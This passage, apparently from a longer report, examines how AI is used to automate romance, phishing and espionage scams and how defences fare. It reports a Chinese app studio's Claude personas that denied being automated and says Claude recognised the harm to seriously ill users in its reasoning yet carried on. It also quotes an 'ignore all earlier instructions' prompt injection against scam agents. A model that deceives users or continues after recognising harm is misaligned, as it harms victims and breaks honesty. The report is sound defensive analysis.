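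### What the interviews could miss

The researchers found their interviewees through charities, survivor networks and existing contacts, so the sample isn't random. Most interviewees were junior and may not have known what the technical staff were testing, and those who had left could describe a compound only as it was when they were there. For safety, the researchers took notes instead of recording the interviews. Two of them independently coded some of the same interviews and agreed closely, so they read the notes consistently, but the accounts themselves could still be inaccurate.

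A more serious limitation is that a scam run by software has no trafficked workers who could escape and talk to researchers, so interviews with compound workers would find human-run scams even if automated ones were common elsewhere. Erin West, a former California prosecutor who leads the anti-scam organisation Operation Shamrock, told Greenberg that an automated group could work from "somebody's two-bedroom apartment".

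Reports from AI companies fill part of this gap, because the companies can see what their models are doing even when no worker comes forward. But they can't see what groups do with open-weight models run on the groups' own computers.

### What AI companies have found since

According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), the groups it had banned, including a scam network apparently in Cambodia, were adding AI to their existing workflows and not designing new ones around it. Most of the scams that companies described in 2026 still fit that description:

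| Operation | What ran without a person | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Fake dating agency (OpenAI, February 2026) | First chat after an advertisement, and some of the chat that followed | The rest of the chat, and all the demands for money |
| Fake law firms (OpenAI, February 2026) | Nothing reported | Ran the scam, using ChatGPT to write and translate |
| Poipet network (OpenAI, July 2026) | Nothing reported | Ran several kinds of scam, using ChatGPT for messages, personas and forged images |
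| Dating-app network (Anthropic, September 2026) | Fake likes, chats in the name of about three-quarters of the profiles, sale of credits | Video calls, social media follows, the remaining chats |
| Russian espionage group (Anthropic, September 2026) | Setting up websites, sending phishing emails, watching for successful break-ins | Set the targets and refined the agents' instructions |

One partly automated romance scam posed as a dating agency, and its workers asked ChatGPT for daily reports on their victims. According to OpenAI, the group bought social media advertisements aimed at Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The advertisements led to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which offered a menu of women and relationships and sent each man to the messaging app Telegram. There, software and human workers shared the conversation.

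A "mentor" then took over and, with ChatGPT's help, pressed the man to pay for a series of "missions", such as buying a VIP card or paying a hotel deposit. The scammers finally demanded a larger sum for invented fees. As in the compounds, the hand-over came just before the demands for money. The scammers' messages suggested that they were working on hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this. OpenAI thinks the targeted advertisements did much to attract victims, and it found no sign that AI-written content was decisive by itself.

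The fake law firms looked for people who had already lost money to fraud and offered to recover it for a 15% fee, paid in advance. Herley had suggested that past victims would be attractive targets for this offer. The scammers used ChatGPT mostly to translate messages.

OpenAI found people in the Poipet network in Cambodia using ChatGPT to create advertisements for "chatter" jobs that promised flights, meals and visas. Other users kept records of workers' debts and fines, and some ChatGPT conversations mentioned escape attempts. This is good evidence that at least one large scam group still wanted more people to hold conversations in 2026, even though it already had a chatbot that could write them.

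### A dating network that mostly ran itself

An app studio in China came closest to end-to-end automation. Anthropic found that it ran more than 20 dating apps aimed at Americans. The apps promised that every profile belonged to a real person, but Claude played about three-quarters of them. During two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these personas talked to at least 25,000 people and handled about 2.36 million messages, an average of at most about 94 per person.

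Users had a limited number of messages and matches and bought coins to get more. The personas had instructions never to admit they were automated, to deflect requests for photos or video calls, and to take each user through a fixed series of conversational stages. Other software faked likes and profile visitors, played pre-recorded "video", and tracked which users had begun to suspect a bot.

The studio also hired gig workers and mixed their profiles in with the others. The workers took live video calls and followed users back on social media, which made the apps seem genuine. They also chatted with users, usually by tapping one of three replies that a smaller model had suggested.

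The scam may have been automated end to end, from the first fake like to the sale of coins, for any user who met only Claude's personas and never insisted on a call. But the operation still depended on people to calm suspicious users. Anthropic gives no figure for how many users never dealt with a person or how much money the studio made.

The studio had also chosen a fraud that was unusually easy to automate. Each purchase was small and gave the user more of what they already wanted, so no senior specialist had to talk anybody into one large payment. Buying coins looks like an ordinary purchase, so the studio didn't need money mules either. The apps could send payments to outside processors and hide this during app store review. A scammer could hardly collect Joan's $140,000 this way.

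This was a large step from a case Anthropic (2025) had described the previous August, in which a Telegram bot wrote dating-app messages for romance scammers to send. Eight months later, the dating network used no new technique for misusing a model, but it ran the personas itself and on a much larger scale.

Claude stayed in character in nearly all the exchanges that Anthropic sampled. The instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single conversation revealed the scheme. In a few cases, including some with users who mentioned a serious illness, Claude recognised the harm in its private reasoning but carried on anyway.

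Anthropic told Greenberg in July that it now tests every new model on simulated romance scams, and that Claude Opus 5 responded appropriately in 97% of them. Gressel's team replied that this figure probably covers complete scams, including the request for money, rather than just the friendly chat.

### When the prize is information

The espionage group, which Anthropic links to the Russian state, went further in automating first contact. Its AI agents researched and registered web domains, configured the servers, sent phishing emails and watched for victims who fell for them. The emails exploited genuine sign-in pages for cloud email, so a victim who logged in normally also gave the attackers access. People stepped in mainly to refine the agents' written instructions.

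The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and took email from at least eight. Anthropic doesn't report how many messages the agents sent, so their success rate is unknown.

A spy also has no cash-out stage, because the goal is the stolen email itself, which software can copy without a bank account or an accomplice. In both this case and the dating network, automation got furthest where the attacker did not need to move a large sum out of a victim's bank account.

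### Three forecasts and what happened

Gressel and colleagues made one of the few forecasts specifically about scams. They expected automation to spread through the hook and line stages while people kept handling the final extraction. The fake dating agency fits this forecast well. The dating-app network, which appeared about eight months after the researchers warned AI companies in August 2025, fits the part about automating the hook and line. But it was not a scam compound, and it removed the final extraction, which the researchers had not foreseen.

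They also wrote of the "inevitability of full automation". They expected compounds to automate because competitors were profiting from it, or because police raids were making captive labour harder to keep. This is hard to reconcile with their expectation that people will still carry out the last stage. The prediction also has no deadline, so events can confirm it but not refute it.

The other two forecasts concern cyberattacks in general. In June 2026, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes Britain and the US, said that AI would transform attack and defence and that "the timeline is not years, it is months". On November 3, Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months.

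*UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports both warnings. It adds that software companies were finding and fixing far more weaknesses, but experts had not yet seen attackers exploit more of them.

Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were using agent software built for security testers, together with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026).

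The June alert therefore got the timing about right, but "fundamentally transform" looks too strong so far. The NCSC says the attackers exploited only known weaknesses, with tools already available to a typical attacker. The more modest forecast in its annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), fits better. There the NCSC judges that AI is unlikely to change attackers' goals but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. Horne's warning is too recent to judge.

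These attacks were break-ins to computer networks, so they are weak evidence about scams. They do show that criminals adopt agents quickly once they can download ones that others have built. No comparable ready-made agent for romance-baiting appears in these reports.

### What experts expect

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk, including fraud and scams. They used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous estimates, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025.

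For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable harm. If governments and companies carried on as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching that level.

Assuming governments and companies took practical, cost-effective precautions, experts' average estimates stayed above 10% for five risks and above 5% for all 24. Fraud was not one of the five, so its average estimate was between about 5% and 10%. It was also not among the five risks that experts rated most severe or the five they most often named as a top concern, but they rated the finance sector as highly vulnerable to it.

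This forecast depends heavily on which losses an expert blames on AI, because Americans may already lose more than $100 billion a year to fraud, by the FTC's upper estimate. If every scam polished with a chatbot counts, losses could pass the threshold even if no scammer used an autonomous agent. The forecast therefore doesn't estimate how likely scams are to become fully automated.

Saeri and colleagues also warn that the experts they surveyed specialise in AI risk, not forecasting, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than their peers. The experts answered before OpenAI and Anthropic published the 2026 cases.

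### Two explanations for the gap

In the week-long texting experiment in early 2025, an AI agent won more trust than the people it was compared with. Yet a year later, scam groups were still advertising for people to chat with targets.

One explanation is that adoption is slow. The compounds are already profitable, so their managers have little reason to rebuild them. New technology often spreads first through new businesses, and the most automated scam so far came from an app studio. On this view, automation will spread as models get cheaper and raids make compounds harder to run.

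The other explanation is that conversation was never the main constraint. Persuading someone to send a large sum, and then moving it out of reach, may limit a group's income more than the number of people it can chat with. This would explain why compounds that use AI every day still keep their best staff for the sinker. But the insiders' reasons combine two problems. Better models may learn to handle a nervous victim's objections, but groups would still need bank accounts to move the money.

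Slow adoption probably explains why the Myanmar division has 260 people on the hook and line stages, and the difficulty of the last stage probably explains many of the other 40. Suppose the senior staff can handle 50 victims a week. If agents replaced the 260 and delivered 500 trusting victims a week instead of 50, the division would save on labour and could choose the richest 50, but it could not take money from the other 450 without more senior staff or an agent that could do their job.

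Future evidence could show whether adoption or cash-out is the main obstacle. If it is adoption, advertisements for chatters should become rare and total losses should rise as agents spread. If it is cash-out, the advertisements could disappear without much change in losses, while the price of mule accounts rises as more scammers compete for them.

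## Defences that depend on the scammer being human

Most scam groups still use AI mainly to draft and translate messages, which already defeats some defences. Other defences will fail only when software replaces the human worker entirely. Software also makes its own mistakes, some of which could help a target or an email filter detect the scam.

### Bad grammar and foreign languages

People often look for bad grammar and odd phrasing to spot a scam. This works when the scammer writes carelessly or in a second language, but language models seldom make these mistakes. Heiding and colleagues asked participants why they had trusted or doubted an email. Participants trusted the language and layout of the AI's emails as much as those of the experts' emails, and the most common reason for suspicion was the sender.

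Checking messages for language mistakes fails as a defence even when the scammer is human, because workers in scam compounds already polish their drafts with ChatGPT. People who expect scams to contain mistakes may also trust a message that has none.

Speakers of smaller languages had extra protection, because a scam group had to find workers who could write to them. Suppose a country has 300,000 adults, and one in 10,000 would pay $2,000. Those 30 victims would pay $60,000 in total, and using software to talk to every adult would cost $30,000, at $0.10 each. A group that also had to spend $50,000 recruiting fluent staff would lose $20,000, while one that relied on a model instead would make $30,000. In a country 100 times larger, the recruitment cost would hardly matter.

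Criminals such as those behind the fake law firms already use AI to cross language barriers. But models tend to write less well in languages with little text to learn from, so the barrier may protect some speakers of those languages a little longer. The largest persuasion experiments took place in Britain and the US, so they can't show how convincing a model would be in Latvian or Icelandic.

### What awareness training achieves

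Much awareness training teaches people to notice a scammer's mistakes and stock stories. The best evidence suggests this training achieves little, even against emails written by people.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian et al., 2025) analyses eight months of simulated phishing at UC San Diego Health, a large American healthcare organisation. The 2023 trial randomly assigned 19,789 employees to five groups, and every employee received one phishing email a month. People who clicked the link saw an ordinary error page in the control group and training material in the other four, either a page of advice or an interactive exercise. In two of those four groups, the material discussed the email they had just fallen for.

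On average, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the choice of email mattered far more. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a notice about their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about vacation policy, and training made almost no difference to the rate for the vacation email. By the end, 56% of employees had clicked at least once. A scammer whose software can easily try many stories could therefore raise the click rate by more than this training lowers it.

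Employees also had to take a general security course every year. Those who had taken it in the past month clicked about as often as those who had last taken it more than a year before.

One reason for the small effect is that people saw the training only when they clicked, which about a tenth of them did in a typical month. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds. Among people in the same groups who saw an interactive exercise, those who finished it had 19% lower odds of clicking later than those who didn't. Ho and colleagues think the exercise may have taught them something, because finishing a page of advice brought no such benefit. But the exercise required an answer to every question, so the people who finished it may already have been more careful.

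Earlier studies found more benefit from training, and Ho and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to those studies' methods. Laboratory volunteers got better at recognising phishing after training, but in one study they spent 15 minutes on it. Siadati and colleagues found that training helped at a company with 19,000 employees, but they did not assign people at random. In two other studies, click rates fell over time, but there was no untrained group for comparison, so the later emails may just have been less tempting.

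Randomised trials in real workplaces have been less encouraging. In a 15-month trial of 14,000 employees by Lain and colleagues, those who received training clicked more often than those who did not. In their later, smaller trial, training helped slightly, but emails that only warned of the consequences of failing worked just as well.

The German university trial is weak evidence that training helps against familiar messages. In 2024, 5.3% of academic staff and 7.0% of other staff clicked on password emails. In the trial, 4.1% of recipients clicked on a similar email. Czybik and colleagues suggest that staff may have become more alert, but add that more people may have been on holiday. 10% of recipients still clicked on the automated personal emails.

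Warnings can still help. Explicit warnings before a phone call more than halved the share of participants playing secretaries who revealed information to the ViKing system. A warning during a scam, perhaps from an assistant that guards the user, may therefore protect people better than a course taken months earlier.

### Filters that match repeated text

Writing a new message for every target takes a person too long, so scammers reuse their text and filters can learn to recognise it. When Heiding and colleagues copied a real spam email for their control group, some email programs blocked it, and the researchers kept rewording it until every program they tested let it through. A language model can do this rewording automatically and send each target a different version.

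In the German trial, the university's commercial filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails, but the university had told the filter to accept mail from the trial's server. Czybik and colleagues do not explain how the filter could then have judged the emails normally, so the figure is weaker evidence than it seems. But Heiding and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Opara and colleagues in which phishing emails written by GPT-4o also got past the filters of major email providers.

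Even when the wording of each message is new, scammers can be exposed by other details they reuse. Czybik and colleagues used the same sender names for many recipients, and note that a filter could have caught their emails that way. Ma, Yanai and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios*, studied 102,054 reports to the Better Business Bureau's public scam tracker. They linked more than 30% of the reports to campaigns that shared internet addresses, email accounts or phone numbers, and the largest campaign accounted for 3,809 reports. Scammers reuse these details because replacing them costs money, even if an AI writes the messages.

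The stories also repeat, and Ma and colleagues sorted the scams into 18 scenarios, including fake job offers and unpaid road tolls. They built software that follows a bank's conversation with a customer about a suspicious payment and works out which scenario the customer is describing. In a test on 1,115 real conversations, it identified the broad type of scam correctly about 84% of the time. The software relies on the customer's account, so it doesn't matter whether a person or a model wrote the scammer's messages. The 84% figure doesn't measure how often the software would mistake an honest payment for a scam.

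### A live call as proof

A live call used to be evidence that the caller was human and was who they claimed to be. The experiments on cloned voices and the alleged $129 million fraud suggest that a familiar voice or face is now poor evidence of identity.

A live video call is still some evidence that a person is involved. The Chinese dating network still needed gig workers to take such calls, and Gressel and colleagues' romance agent never had to make one. Insisting on a call may therefore obstruct a fully automated scam. It does much less against the compounds, where workers use face-swapping software on video calls. None of these cases shows how often a video call would expose an agent, and better software could soon make the gig workers unnecessary.

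### Workers who tire, refuse or escape

A human scammer who chats with dozens of victims gets tired and makes mistakes, but an AI agent can stay just as patient with each one after forty nights of conversation.

Some workers may also take pity on a victim, though there is no good estimate of how many scams fail for that reason. A model's safety training could partly substitute for conscience, but a scammer can pick a model that complies and run thousands of copies of it, whereas a scam compound has to threaten each worker separately.

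Workers who leave the compounds can become witnesses, and much of what researchers know about the compounds comes from interviews with them. If the division in Myanmar automated its scripted conversations, it would have about 40 potential witnesses instead of 300. They would include the senior staff, who probably have more to lose by talking. A money mule could still go to the police, but the student in Joan's case might know only that a "payments manager" sent him messages, and that manager could also have been an agent.

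Software can leave records that are more useful than a witness's memory. OpenAI, for example, could read the fake dating agency's daily reports on its victims. But if a group runs an open-weight model on its own computers, the police have to find and seize those computers before they can read any records.

### Laws that require an AI to identify itself

If people can't recognise an AI, the law can require it to identify itself, as the EU's AI Act has since 2 August 2026. Under Article 50, providers of AI systems that talk directly to people must design them so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. National authorities do most of the enforcement. According to the law firm Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred*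 (2026), an amendment in July postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI to December 2027, but not this duty.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply the AI Act's transparency duty to autonomous agents. An agent must disclose that it is an AI and on whose behalf it is acting, and must identify itself when asked. The guidelines add that one notice may not be enough for older people, or for financial advice or AI companions. They aren't binding, and Lexgo's *AI & Transparency series* argues that they go further than the Act because they cover any agent capable of interacting with people, rather than only systems "intended" to do so.

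In the US, many states have passed rules of their own. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Chatbot laws*, counted 11 states with laws on consumer chatbots by June 2026. Maine and Utah, which are not on that list, have more general disclosure rules. The law firm Wiley compares several of these laws in *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management*:

| State | Start date | When the chatbot must disclose that it is an AI |
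|---|---|---|
| Maine | September 2025 | Whenever a reasonable consumer could take it for a person |
| Utah | Amended May 2025 | Usually only when a consumer clearly asks |
| New York | November 2025 | For AI companions, at the start and again during long conversations |
| Connecticut | October 2026 | For AI companions, at the start and every three hours |
| Washington | January 2027 | For AI companions, at the start and every three hours |

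New York can fine an AI companion operator up to $15,000 a day. California's AI companion law, in force since January 2026, lets injured users sue and applies wherever the operator is based, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*.

Honest companies will be the first to follow laws that require AI agents to disclose that they are machines. A scammer who builds his own agent probably counts as its provider under EU law, so he should make it disclose this too. But he already risks prison for fraud, so the threat of a fine for not disclosing it adds little deterrence.

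The EU duty also does not cover many of the tools that scammers use. It does not apply to a language model by itself, and the European Commission exempts open-source components that are not complete AI systems. The duty does not apply when a person reviews and sends an AI-drafted reply, which is how most compound workers use ChatGPT.

Disclosure rules may hinder people who fight scams. The EU exempts AI systems that the law authorises for investigating crime, such as an undercover AI agent run by the police. A private company that used AI personas for scambaiting might not qualify, and would then have to tell scammers that they were talking to a machine. The rules may also mislead ordinary users. Once people are used to chatbots that identify themselves, they may assume that anyone who doesn't is human.

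The laws could still work against operators who need to look legitimate, such as the Chinese dating network, which depended on app stores. A regulator could penalise a missing disclosure without proving how much each user lost.

Commercial model providers could help too, by training their models to admit that they are AI even when a customer instructs them not to. The three models that Gressel and colleagues tested never admitted to being AI. The European Commission encourages safeguards inside the model, but Article 50 does not require them. Even if every commercial provider adopted them, a scammer could switch to an open model.

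### Detecting scam emails with AI

AI can also read emails on the defender's behalf. Heiding and colleagues asked two models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, how suspicious they found 381 emails. The models could see the sender's address, the subject and the text. The table shows how many emails each model rated as more likely suspicious than not:

| Type of email | Number | Flagged by Claude | Flagged by GPT-4o |
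|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written, sent in the trial | 51 | 100% | 15% |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 50 | 100% | 50% |
| Written by Llama 3.1 | 50 | 100% | 22% |
| Written by GPT-4o | 50 | 100% | 14% |
| Written by o1-preview | 50 | 100% | 4% |
| Written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50 | 100% | 2% |
| Written by human experts | 9 | 100% | 55% |
| Ordinary phishing | 53 | 81% | 69% |
| Legitimate | 18 | 0% | 11% |

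Claude caught 97% of the phishing emails and raised no false alarms, but the test included only 18 legitimate emails, so its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 18%. Even a rate of 5% would be a nuisance, because an office worker who receives 50 legitimate emails a day would see two or three false warnings.

The 97% also depends on the mix of emails. The researchers' own tool wrote 301 of the 363 phishing emails, using the same basic instructions, so a detector that recognised its typical output would score well. Claude missed only ordinary phishing emails that the researchers had collected from public databases.

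The result also does not show that AI-written text has a recognisable style. Claude flagged all the experts' emails too, and it often explained its suspicions by pointing to the sender's address or other sender details. A scammer who wrote from a colleague's hijacked account would remove that clue. Opara and colleagues, however, looked for stylistic signs, and their method detected phishing written by GPT-4o with 96% accuracy.

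Stylistic clues may not stay useful for long. GPT-4o flagged half of the emails written by GPT-3.5, the oldest of the five models, but at most 22% of those written by any of the others. Scammers can also test their messages before sending them. Czybik and colleagues describe a system by Qi and colleagues in which one model writes a phishing email and another criticises it until the email no longer looks suspicious.

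A scam email detector should last longer if scammers can't test their emails on it first. A mismatch between the sender's address and claimed identity should stay useful for detection longer than any quirk of style, because better writing can't remove it.

Cost is unlikely to prevent the use of such detectors. Heiding and colleagues put the cost at $3 to $9 per 1,000 emails, or less than a cent each, while their automated phishing cost five cents an email. The defender also has to check legitimate emails, but the researchers estimate that most of the models would still prevent more losses than they cost to run.

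### Invented facts and hidden instructions

Language models sometimes produce false statements that serve no purpose. Czybik and colleagues suspected that this caused the inappropriate content in the four emails they removed from their trial. In a long conversation, an agent may also contradict itself or forget what the other person has said.

These mistakes help only people who are looking for them. In the week-long texting experiment, participants excused the agent's lapses at the time, but nearly all identified the AI once they knew that one partner was a machine. Models with better memories will make fewer such mistakes.

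Agents may also make the same mistakes as each other. If a group runs thousands of copies of one model with the same instructions, a phone company that finds a telltale habit in one copy could use it to identify the rest. Hundreds of human workers would have more varied habits. The group can vary the instructions or switch models, so this method might work only until the group notices that its agents are being detected.

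A target can also try to make an agent reveal that it is an AI. The agent has to read every reply, and a reply can contain a prompt injection. For example, someone who receives a suspicious text could tell the sender to ignore all earlier instructions and write a recipe for soup. A poorly protected agent might obey, and one with access to a list of mule accounts might even disclose the list.

None of the experiments described here tried this on a scam agent, so its success rate is unknown. It will probably fall over time, because developers train models to resist such instructions to protect honest users, and scammers benefit from the same training. A scammer can also keep the account details from the agent until a victim is ready to pay. If Joan's son gets no recipe, he has learned very little, since a human scammer wouldn't send one either.

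## Defences that depend on scammers being few

Spotting a scam protects one person, but the scammer can then try someone else. Many defences therefore aim to remove the scammer. Police raid his office, a platform closes his account, or a registrar shuts down his website. These defences deal with scammers one at a time, so they fail if a scammer can replace whatever he loses for almost nothing.

Removing fake profiles makes a scam unprofitable only if each replacement costs more than it earns before the platform removes it too. Suppose a fake profile costs $100 and brings in $10 a day. If the platform takes 60 days to close it, it brings in $600, but if the platform closes it within five days, it brings in at most $50 and the scammer loses money on it.

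Automation has lowered some replacement prices much more than others. The first three prices below come from Gressel and colleagues and Heiding and colleagues. The fourth, reported by the security company Group-IB, is what criminals charge for mule accounts at European banking apps for freelancers.

| What the scammer loses | Price of a replacement |
|---|---|
| Web domain | About $1 |
| Fake investment site | About $200 for the first copy, then almost nothing |
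| Social media profile | $70–100 |
| Mule account | $300–700 |
| Agent that chats with victims | Almost nothing, if he kept a copy |

### Raids and arrests

Governments have freed thousands of people from scam compounds. In February 2025, Thailand cut off electricity, fuel and internet to several border towns in Myanmar, and local armed groups then released about 7,000 people from compounds around Myawaddy. That October, Myanmar's army raided KK Park, one of the best-known compounds, and reported finding more than 2,000 people there.

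Losses reported to the FBI still rose by 26% in 2025. This doesn't show that the raids failed, because losses might have risen faster without them and the total includes many crimes unconnected to the compounds. But if the raids did reduce losses, the effect wasn't large enough to stand out in the total.

A raid on a scam compound is expensive for its owners, who have to find new buildings, guards and workers. A group that uses agents loses much less. Its instructions, victim records and chat histories are files, so anyone with a backup can resume the conversations from another country the same day, and the victims may not notice a gap.

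Arresting the right person could matter more than before, however. A scam compound can replace a junior worker, but a scam that one person runs from a flat ends when the police arrest that person, unless somebody else has the files. But the police can only investigate so many people. If they can complete 50 investigations a year and there are 100 scammers, each has a 50% chance of arrest. With 1,000 scammers, the chance falls to 5%, and prison becomes a much weaker deterrent.

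### Sanctions

Sanctions cut a group off from banks and business partners and freeze its property. In October 2025, the US and Britain imposed them on the Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate they accused of running scam compounds, and US prosecutors moved to seize bitcoin then worth about $15 billion. The company denies wrongdoing.

Sanctions hurt an organisation that owns hotels and office towers, because it can't easily put them under a new name. They do little to three people with rented servers and no public identity. If automation shifts scams from large compounds to small groups, sanctions against the scammers themselves will affect a smaller share of the scam business.

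Sanctions against money launderers should stay effective for longer, because many scammers share the same few services. The US Treasury cut off the Huione Group, a Cambodian financial group, from the US financial system after accusing it of laundering scam proceeds. An agent can't copy a laundering network, though scammers can move to a competitor.

### Bans, rate limits and takedowns

Scam profiles often last long enough to repay their cost. Spokoyny and colleagues found that accounts contacting their scambaiting personas had a median age of 60 days, and a tenth were more than two years old. Some scammers may have bought old accounts, so an account's age doesn't show how long it had been used for scams.

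The first platform also has little time to act. In 63% of conversations, the scammer asked to move to another app. Spokoyny and colleagues put the typical point at 11 messages in one passage of their paper and 24 in another. Once the victim has moved to WhatsApp, closing the scammer's original profile no longer ends the conversation.

A rate limit, which caps how many strangers an account can contact, matters more when the scammer is an agent. A human worker who can manage only 30 chats seldom reaches the cap, but an agent reaches it at once and needs more accounts. Suppose a $100 profile can contact 20 strangers a day. Over 60 days, it reaches 1,200 people at about 8 cents each. If the platform lowers the cap to five a day and closes the profile after five days, the profile reaches only 25 people, at $4 each. At that price, the scammer in the earlier example would have to be selective again.

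Scammers respond by running more accounts. *Researchers Warn of AI-Enhanced Phone Fraud Ecosystem* (Muncaster, 2026) reports a warning from the company Human Security that AI is making it much easier to set up a phone farm, a bank of phones used to operate many accounts at once.

Blocklists and website takedowns cost scammers almost nothing. Basta, Carpentier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Game of Phones* that a blocked caller can immediately try someone else. The caller can also fake the number that appears on the victim's screen. At the 10% click rate from the German university and the middle conversion rate from Heiding and colleagues, each phishing email brings in about 32 cents and costs 4 cents to write. A filter would have to block each $1 domain by its third message to make the phishing unprofitable, but filters typically take about 100 messages.

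Blocking is still worthwhile because each blocked message protects whoever would have received it. However, defenders must keep updating it, and it does little to put scammers out of business.

### When reports outgrow the reviewers

Banks, platforms and police forces rely on people to decide which reports need action. Automation gives these reviewers more work, because each additional scam takes up their time.

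Suppose a bank has ten reviewers who can each handle 50 scam reports a day, enough to read all 450 it usually receives. If reports rise tenfold to 4,500, the team can still read only 500, which leaves 4,000, or 89%, unread each day. After five days, the backlog is 20,000 reports, which would take the team 40 working days to clear. If reviewers take the oldest first, a victim's new report could wait about two months, while the stolen savings could be forwarded the same afternoon.

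The bank could prioritise the largest losses. That would cover most of the money, since losses of $10,000 or more make up 93% of the total dollar amount reported to the FTC. But it would leave out people with small savings, the group newly exposed to scams because conversations now cost scammers little.

Software can do better than a first-come queue without being very accurate. Suppose 450 of the 4,500 reports need urgent action. A team that reads 500 at random will find about 50 of them. If software picks out 90% of the urgent reports and wrongly flags at most about 2% of the rest, the same team can read all the flagged reports and will find 405 urgent ones. Probably no one would read the 45 urgent reports that the software misses each day.

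Scammers can also add to the queue deliberately. An agent can write a false complaint about an honest customer for a few cents, and somebody at the bank has to read it.

### Wasting a scammer's time

Scambaiters have traditionally tried to waste scammers' time. Some answer phone scammers with Lenny, a set of recordings of a confused old man. One scambaiter interviewed for *Beyond the Prank* (2026) said that scammers now "catch on very quickly" to it. Most interviewees were open to using AI, and some already used language models to develop characters.

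The Australian company Apate runs the largest such effort described here. Phone companies and banks send suspected scammers to its bots. Lacsina's *AI bots waste 17 years of scammers' time* reports the company's own totals of 2.5 million conversations and 17 years of scammers' time, or about three and a half minutes per conversation. Earlier figures from one phone company, reported in GSMA's *Apate.ai use case* (2025), were lower, at more than 280,000 diverted calls and more than 100 days of wasted time, or roughly half a minute per call.

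At $2.25 an hour, 17 years of work would cost scammers about $335,000, or 13 cents a conversation. More importantly, a human scammer on the phone to a bot can't call anyone else. CommBank (2025) gives this as a reason for using Apate's bots. It doesn't apply to an AI agent, because one copy can talk to the bot while another calls a real person. The agent's operator pays only for computing, and the defender pays a similar bill.

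Basta and colleagues built a game to find the best stalling tactics. Language models played both a scammer who wanted card details and a baiter who tried to keep the scammer talking, in 300 conversations of up to 50 turns. Delays and counter-questions worked best. With DeepSeek in both roles, conversations lasted 42 turns on average and the scammer won 41% of them, compared with 88% for Mixtral. The scoring treats time spent as a loss to the scammer, but for an AI agent that loss could be close to zero.

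Australia's reported scam losses fell by 25.9% in 2024. *Disrupting scammers with an army of AI bots*, from Australia's Economic Accelerator, says the National Anti-Scam Centre partly credits this kind of disruption. The national total doesn't measure how much the bots contributed.

### Asking for the account number

A baiter can do more damage by finding out where the scammer wants the money sent. The bank that holds this mule account can then close it, or other banks can block payments to it. An agent's operator has to pay to replace the account, just as a human scammer would.

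In *Send to which account?*, Siadati, Jafarian and Jafarikhah (2025) studied an email system for five months. ChatGPT posed as a possible victim and wrote to 2,638 addresses that had sent scams. Of these, 1,285 replied and 466 revealed a mule account, which is 18% of everyone contacted and 36% of those who replied. The paper's headline figure of 32% matches another passage, which reports 509 successes in 1,599 conversations, but not the counts above. Half of the successes took no more than 3.3 days.

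Staff checked every message before it went out, but for most of the trial they could not change the wording. They could edit messages only in the last phase, which lasted 34 days. The success rate was about the same without editing (17.8%) as with it (17.3%). Successes came faster when staff could edit, after 3.8 days on average instead of 8.9, but there was less time in that phase for slow ones to be recorded.

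These scammers wanted a quick payment, so they had good reason to say where to send it. Romance-baiting scammers reveal much less. Cryptocurrency addresses appeared in 2.9% of the conversations that Spokoyny and colleagues analysed and Cash App accounts in 3.7%, typically after at least 70 messages. The researchers' language model cost at most about $2 a day, but the system needed human supervision and engaged only 12% of the 4,725 accounts that made contact.

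A scammer can also ask for cryptocurrency and create a new address for each victim for free. ReverseAU's *CBA AI Decoys Log 272,000 Conversations With Scammers* describes a scammer posing as Elon Musk who first demanded bitcoin from one of CommBank's bots. The bot kept him talking for 258 messages over two days, until he supplied an Australian bank account.

### A model of scammers and baiters

If many of the people who answer are baiters, a scammer has to work out which ones are real victims. Satyam and colleagues model this as a game in which he can mistake a real victim for a baiter and lose a payment, or trust a baiter and reveal a mule account. A baiter is therefore a more damaging false positive than someone who only wastes the scammer's time.

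The scammer starts with a belief, p, that the other person is a real victim. If 30% of his conversations are with baiters, p starts at 0.70. After each turn he sees one of three signals, with these assumed probabilities:

| Signal | From a real victim | From a baiter |
|---|---|---|
| Looks genuine | 70% | 20% |
| Ambiguous | 25% | 50% |
| Suspicious | 5% | 30% |

He then updates his belief by Bayes' rule. After one suspicious signal it becomes

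(0.70 × 0.05) / (0.70 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.30) = 0.28.

The conversation moves from building trust to introducing the story, then to the request, and finally to disclosure, when the scammer says where to send the money. He can give up at any point. The chance of moving on from either of the first two stages is

1 / (1 + e^(−5(p − 0.40))),

so that one suspicious signal lowers it from 82% to 35%. A baiter that asks for account details too early produces more suspicious signals, while one that waits may never reach the last stage.

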